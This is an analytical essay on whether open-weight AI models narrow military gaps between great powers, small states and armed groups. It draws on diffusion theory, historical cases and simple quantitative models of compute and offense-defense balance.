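Cai and Zhang (2025), two scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai, make a strong version of the levelling claim in *Unintended Beneficiaries of Military AI*. They argue that AI methods carry over from one task to another more easily than older weapons technology did. A state that learns to make nuclear material still has to learn to build small warheads and missiles, and each takes its own specialists and factories. By contrast, after the United Arab Emirates imported drone technology from Turkey and China, its EDGE Group reportedly applied the algorithms to ground robots, patrol boats and air defence.

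Cai and Zhang add that border officials can't easily tell a civilian model from a military one, that a trained model costs almost nothing to copy, and that a small state can use local data to make its version better than a foreign one. They conclude that great powers are losing their monopolies on military technology.

Armies can copy open-weight models, but they also have to run the copies. Azerbaijan's 2020 drone campaign against Armenia is a leading example in the argument that these models spread military capability, but Azerbaijan flew Turkish and Israeli aircraft. The campaign is better evidence for the value of being able to buy good drones than for the value of free software.

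The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) makes a more modest, mainly economic case for middle powers. It advises them to spend their money on adapting published models rather than training national ones from scratch, which soon fall behind. Oleksandr Bornyakov, Ukraine's acting digital minister, writes in the foreword that sovereignty means "owning the adaptation layer". The institute concedes that countries using free models still depend on other people's chips and clouds. Huawei, for instance, has marketed DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud service in South Africa.

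If most of the value comes from adapting models, a small state doesn't need to own the best one. But the states best at adapting them would probably gain most, and many small states are not among them.

### Why money and organisation decide who adopts

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz sets out a widely used theory of who adopts a new way of fighting. He argues that a state or other actor needs the money to buy or build the technology, and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training and operations to use it.

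Money can achieve little without the second requirement. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its admirals were committed to battleships and saw carriers mainly as a source of spotter planes for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and used carriers as floating airfields.

Horowitz applied the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He described two possible futures without choosing between them. If military AI stays close to commercial AI, it should spread quickly and narrow the gaps between armed forces. If the most important military systems have no civilian equivalent, or if the computing costs too much for most countries, rich countries should extend their military lead.

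Companies now publish the weights of models good enough for much staff work and some cyber operations, which fits the levelling future. Horowitz also expected that running a trained model would take far less computing than training it. That has held for the vision models on drones, but a state that wants to run a thousand agents on Kimi K3 would still need about 168 chips.

The theory also suggests where militaries will resist. Project Maven began as software for analysing drone video, and the Pentagon could adopt it fairly easily because it threatened nobody's status. The US Navy didn't go on to buy an armed drone based on the X-47B, which could take off from and land on a carrier by itself, and Horowitz blames bureaucratic resistance. An assistant that summarises reports is more like Maven. Replacing crewed aircraft with swarms of drones would be much harder because it would remove the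 jobs that lead to the top of an air force. Free access to a model doesn't remove this resistance, and rich states often have the most prestigious units to protect.

### Electricity as a test case

In *Engines of Power* (2021), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe make the best case that the gains go to states with the most complements, the other things a technology needs before it pays off. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology, one that has many uses, keeps improving, and pays off only when other things change around it. Other scholars, including Daniel Drezner, expect such technologies to spread quickly and reduce military gaps between states, because private companies develop them and the fixed costs are low. Ding and Dafoe reply that having a technology is different from adopting it widely, and give the example of a navy with only one electric generator.

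Their evidence comes from Britain and Russia. In 1904 Russian forces were the first to jam enemy radio in combat. Russia couldn't build on that success because its electrical industry was weak. Its electricity production per person didn't reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. By 1914 about half of the British battle fleet could fire its guns together electrically from a central position.

To test whether Russia was simply slow to adopt anything new, Ding and Dafoe compare electricity with the submarine, which entered service in the same period but had few other uses. All the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets by 1913. A navy could buy submarines, but adopting electricity depended on having many trained electricians across the country.

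Electricity also let factories produce more. Britain had 154 aeroplanes when the First World War began, and its factories were making 30,000 a year by the end. If open-weight models make civilian firms more productive, a state with a large industrial sector can make more drones and shells even if its army never uses the models.

All this took decades. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but needed about 15 years to adopt it fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. By that standard, a defence ministry that has given all its staff a chatbot is still at an early stage of adopting AI.

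Ding finds the same pattern in economic history. He told Wang (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, that countries led past industrial revolutions by spreading general-purpose technologies across their whole economies, helped by broad technical education. They had not always monopolised the newest inventions. Ding (2023) told US senators that this argument mostly concerns economic growth and has less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. One such way is cyber operations, where a few dozen skilled people can do serious damage without a strong economy behind them.

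On this evidence, "small states" is too broad a category. Open weights should help Singapore a lot because it has money and engineers. They should help much less in a poorer country that has a bigger army but few engineers.

### Whether cheap software and drones lower both barriers

A good reply to Horowitz and Ding is that cheap software and cheap drones make adoption both more affordable and easier to organise. Almost any army can afford a $100 guidance module or a $2,500 gaming card. A brigade can add a drone company without abolishing anything, and soldiers in Ukraine learned to use onboard guidance in a day or less. Armies without fighter pilots also don't have to overcome objections from them.

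Unlike electricity, AI can do some of the work of adapting a military to use it. A coding agent can connect a model to an army's old databases, which a small state would once have needed contractors to do. This difference is probably the weakest point in the comparison, and it could shorten the delay from decades to years.

The reply works well for explaining how a weak side gets started, but less well for how it keeps an advantage, because whatever becomes cheap for the weak side also becomes cheap for the strong side. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that low-cost drones helped Ukraine against a larger army, but the advantage eroded once both sides had them.

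According to Horowitz, if no country can stay ahead in quality for long, countries may again try to win on quantity. Open weights make this more likely because they give everyone a similar model, leaving chips, drones and trained people as the main differences. Militaries also still have to decide which officers to promote and which regiments to disband, which a coding agent can't do for them.

### Two states with the same weights

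States with the same model can still differ greatly in how many copies they can run. In an invented example, one state has 100,000 B300 accelerators and another has 500. Both download Kimi K3, which needs eight B300s per copy. The first can run 12,500 copies and the second 62.

Suppose the larger state already had a comparable model and the smaller state had none. The release lets the smaller state run 62 copies, an enormous change for its own officers. But the larger state still runs about 200 times as many, and its lead falls only from 12,500 copies to 12,438, or by half a percent.

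The file does save the smaller state far more time. Training the largest Chinese models took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations. If each chip manages $10^{15}$ useful operations per second, a plausible round number for training, then

$$\frac{2 \times 10^{25}}{500 \times 10^{15}} = 4 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds},$$

or about 15 months with every chip the smaller state owns. The larger state could do the same job in a little over two days. The smaller state would also have had to find the researchers and the data, and pay for failed experiments. So publication removes most of the disadvantage in getting a model and almost none of the disadvantage in running it.

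Large installations make the ratio slightly worse for the smaller state. At the 64 per installation recommended for regular service, the larger state has 1,562 installations and the smaller has seven. The smaller state loses a seventh of its capacity if one of its installations fails.

Sometimes the 200 to 1 gap hardly matters. One server is nearly enough for a thousand staff officers, so 62 servers could support about 60,000, which is more staff officers than many countries have. Once every officer has an assistant and the model has translated every intercepted message, another thousand copies add nothing. Extra copies also do little when something else is the limit. For example, if a state has 200 missiles and good information on 200 targets, using more copies to plan strikes won't give it more missiles.

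Numbers matter a great deal in a search. At roughly 40 long runs per server per day, the smaller state could make about 2,480 attempts a day to find a flaw in enemy software, and the larger state 500,000. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of finding the flaw, and the attempts are independent, the chance of finding it after $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

For an easy flaw, with $p$ at one in 1,000, the smaller state has a 92% chance of success on the first day, and the larger state is practically certain to succeed. For a hard flaw, with $p$ at one in 100,000, the smaller state's chance is about 2% and the larger state's is about 99%. The smaller state can therefore keep up on easy flaws but falls far behind on hard ones, even with identical weights.

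The example also leaves out the better closed models the larger state may have, and the fact that most of a country's chips serve civilian customers. In a war, its government might take over some of those chips, which is one way an industrial base becomes military power.

### The rival great power and the chip controls

In 2024 the US government worried that American open weights would help rival powers. NTIA, an agency in the Commerce Department, noted in *Geopolitical Considerations* that many American open models were then more advanced than most closed models developed elsewhere. A rival could download one instead of training its own, and spend the savings on military versions for tasks such as target recognition and drone swarms. This would weaken American chip controls, as analysts at CSET also feared.

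The agency also listed benefits of open American models, which could strengthen ties with South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines, France and Poland, and make developing countries less likely to choose a rival's models. It concluded that nobody knew how much open models added to what rivals could do without them. One piece of evidence for a small effect was that hackers linked to foreign states had been using ChatGPT, a closed service, although they could have run an open model unobserved.

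The worry that American open-weight models would help China's military made sense when Chinese military researchers were building on Llama. It makes much less sense in 2026, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The PLA can get little from Amazon's Ergo that it can't get from Kimi K3.1 Pro. The worry would become serious again if American companies started publishing open-weight models clearly better than anything made in China.

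Chip controls also limit a rival's use of a published model. The rival does not need chips to train the model, but it still needs them to run it at scale, which is why PLA units were asking for export-controlled Nvidia hardware to use with DeepSeek and Qwen. A rival that has the weights but too few accelerators faces the same limit as the smaller state in the example, though it has far more than 500 accelerators.

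Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, an essay from the summer of 2026, argues that controls still gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI. Its evidence includes Chinese models' 41% share of Hugging Face downloads over the previous year. The essay acknowledges that downloads don't translate directly into products or revenue, and they are an even weaker guide to military strength. It makes a persuasive case about whose models the world's programmers will build on, but the number of chips a state can get still matters for military power.

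### The open letter and Amodei's reply

On 24 July 2026, during Washington's debate over banning Chinese open-weight models, 25 companies and other organisations signed NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter in favour of open models. The signatories include Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and the military software company Palantir. The letter argues that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. It concedes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

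Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or products built on open models. Their letter is about American business and cybersecurity, and it doesn't cover whether foreign armies gain.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied within days in a statement on the company's website. He worries most that an authoritarian government, above all China's, will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for permanent military superiority or extreme repression at home. He says it doesn't matter whether that government publishes the models, and that the most dangerous one might be trained in secret and given only to the PLA and the security services. His second worry is that people will misuse powerful models for cyber or biological attacks. He thinks open-weight models may carry more risk of this than closed ones, wherever they come from.

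Beijing could probably obtain a Chinese laboratory's weights whether or not the laboratory published them, so publication adds little to what the PLA can use. This is a strong objection to the claim that open weights mainly help a rival great power. The countries that gain access are those without their own AI laboratories.

Amodei supports three measures instead of a ban: tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Chip controls and limits on distillation would also hold back Anthropic's competitors, so the company has a commercial interest in them. Both measures rest on his premise that China can't overtake the United States without American chips, a forecast that Chinese chipmakers are trying to prove wrong.

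He and the signatories disagree most sharply about defence. They expect broad access to help defenders, while he thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more. He gives biology as his example. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, but developing and distributing a defence would take years.

### Armed groups and what they could get otherwise

The strongest argument that armed groups gain most is based on what each actor could get without the release. A great power can train, steal, or distil a good model, while a militia has to wait until somebody publishes one.

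Commey's model puts this into numbers. Suppose a laboratory withholds a model. An actor then finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per year, so the chance that it still has none after $t$ years is $e^{-\lambda t}$. If the laboratory had published, the actor would have had the model from the start. When the model is worth $q$ to that actor, publication therefore adds, on average,

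$$q\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

to its capability at time $t$.

Commey uses a rate of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, 0.70 for defenders spread across many organisations, and about zero for opportunistic attackers. The first two rates mean average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. The table applies these rates to a great power, a small state and an armed group purely as an illustration. Commey chose the rates as examples, and nobody has measured them for these actors.

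| Illustrative actor | $\lambda$ | Added at one year | Added if $q$ is 100, 10 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great power | 0.95 | 0.39$q$ | 39 |
| Small state | 0.70 | 0.50$q$ | 5 |
| Armed group | 0 | 1.00$q$ | 1 |

If the model is worth the same to everyone, the armed group gains most and the great power least. But a great power has more chips, data and weapons to use with the model. If the model is worth 100 to the great power, 10 to the small state and 1 to the armed group, the order reverses. For the small state to gain more than the great power at one year, the model has to be worth at least $e^{-0.25}$, or 78%, as much to the small state as to the great power. For the armed group, the threshold is 39%. The model might be worth that much to an armed group for a single attack on a hospital's computers, but this is very unlikely for military power in general.

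Here too, the two ways of measuring relative gain give opposite results. If the laboratory withholds the model, the great power can expect 61 points after a year and the small state 5, a ratio of about 12. If the laboratory publishes it, they have 100 and 10. Publication therefore lowers the ratio to 10 but widens the gap from 56 points to 90.

The formula assumes that the laboratory sticks to its announced policy, that each actor's rate stays constant, that one actor's success has no effect on another's, and that a substitute is either fully adequate or useless. The basic version also assumes that everyone can use a published model immediately, which is unrealistic for a model as large as Kimi K3. If a small state needs 18 months to buy servers and approve the system, publication adds nothing to its capability at one year. Commey allows for such delays in an extension of the formula.

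Independence is probably the least realistic assumption for small states and armed groups, because they are mostly waiting for the same release from another company. If Moonshot withheld its next model, Z.ai or Amazon might publish a similar one a few months later, and every small state would get it on the same day. Withholding one model would therefore delay them only briefly. If every company stopped publishing, the rate for many small states would fall towards zero, and they would lose nearly the full $q$.

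In Commey's simulations, controlled access, early access for selected defenders, release with safeguards, and release with hardly any safeguards are each the best policy under some conditions. Controlled access does best when opportunistic misuse is severe and sophisticated adversaries are slow to find substitutes.

Organisation matters for armed groups too. Horowitz used his theory to explain which terrorist groups took up suicide bombing, and he measured a group's flexibility by its age. Critics writing in H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum on international security, argued that size would be a better measure. By either measure, a small new group can probably change its methods more easily than a large old one, but it is also likely to have the fewest servers and engineers.

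How much a group gains also depends on its opponent. A gang with a better hacking model gains an advantage over a poor country's tax office, which can't afford security staff, but gains little over a well-defended intelligence agency that had a better model months earlier.

### When both attack and defence improve

A small state might be less safe after a release even if it gets the same model as its enemy, because attackers may make better use of it than defenders. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) find that in simple models of hacking and of invasion, extra investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

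Take a system with $N$ hidden flaws. The attacker finds $A$ of them and the defender finds and fixes $D$, with neither number above $N$. If the two search independently, the attacker can expect to be left with

$$A\left(1 - \frac{D}{N}\right)$$

flaws that it can use. With 100 flaws and equal effort, the attacker has 9 usable flaws when each side finds 10, and 25 when each finds 50. When each finds 90, it is back to 9, and when each finds all 100 it has none. At low effort the two sides mostly find different flaws, but at high effort the defender has fixed almost everything.

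Now suppose a small state's system has 1,000 flaws, and a great power searches it 200 times as hard as the small state does. At first the small state finds and fixes one flaw, while the great power finds 200, nearly all of them usable. If better models make both sides ten times as effective, the small state fixes 10 and the great power finds all 1,000, so it can use the remaining 990. If models make both sides a hundred times as effective, the great power can use only 900. Running more copies of the model no longer helps it, because it has already found every flaw, while the small state's defence keeps improving. At a thousand times the original effectiveness, the small state has fixed every flaw.

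The great power would be safe much earlier. If its system also had 1,000 flaws, it would have fixed them all by the tenfold stage, when the small state had fixed only 1% of its own. Better models could therefore make a small state more vulnerable for a long time before they made it safe, and the small state could do little harm in return.

These figures assume that no new flaws appear and that defenders repair whatever they find, but real repairs take time, particularly on military equipment. Two things help the small state, though. If both sides run the same weights, they will probably tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that such overlap favours the defender. The small state also shares most of its software with other countries, so its makers and other users fix many of the flaws. The state has to find and fix flaws alone only in equipment that few other countries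 use, such as an uncommon radar.

The invasion model works in a similar way. A border has ten points where an attacker might cross. The attacker needs twice the defender's force to break through at any point, and no more than one unit of force is useful at each. If both sides have two units, the defender has to spread them out, with only 0.2 at each point. The attacker sends one unit to each of two points, loses 0.4 at each, and gets 1.2 units across. If both sides have five units, the defender can put 0.5 at each point, and nothing gets through. Even an attacker with 100 units would fail against that defense, because it could use only one at each point.

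This is the most encouraging result for small states because a defender only has to cover its border densely enough, not match a larger enemy. Cheap drones might make that affordable, and onboard guidance helps by making each drone more effective. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the pattern may hold for defence against drone swarms but probably not for missile defence.

The invasion model covers one battle without reinforcements. In a long war, the larger state could keep attacking until the defender ran out of drones, and the outcome would depend on whose factories replaced them faster. Having the same AI model as the enemy wouldn't help the defender replace its drones faster.

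Averages are also a poor guide to the risk of terrorism, because a government can close 99 out of 100 gaps in its defenses and still suffer a terrible attack through the last one. Amodei's biological example is the extreme case, because an attacker could need only one pathogen, while defenders would have to protect whole populations.
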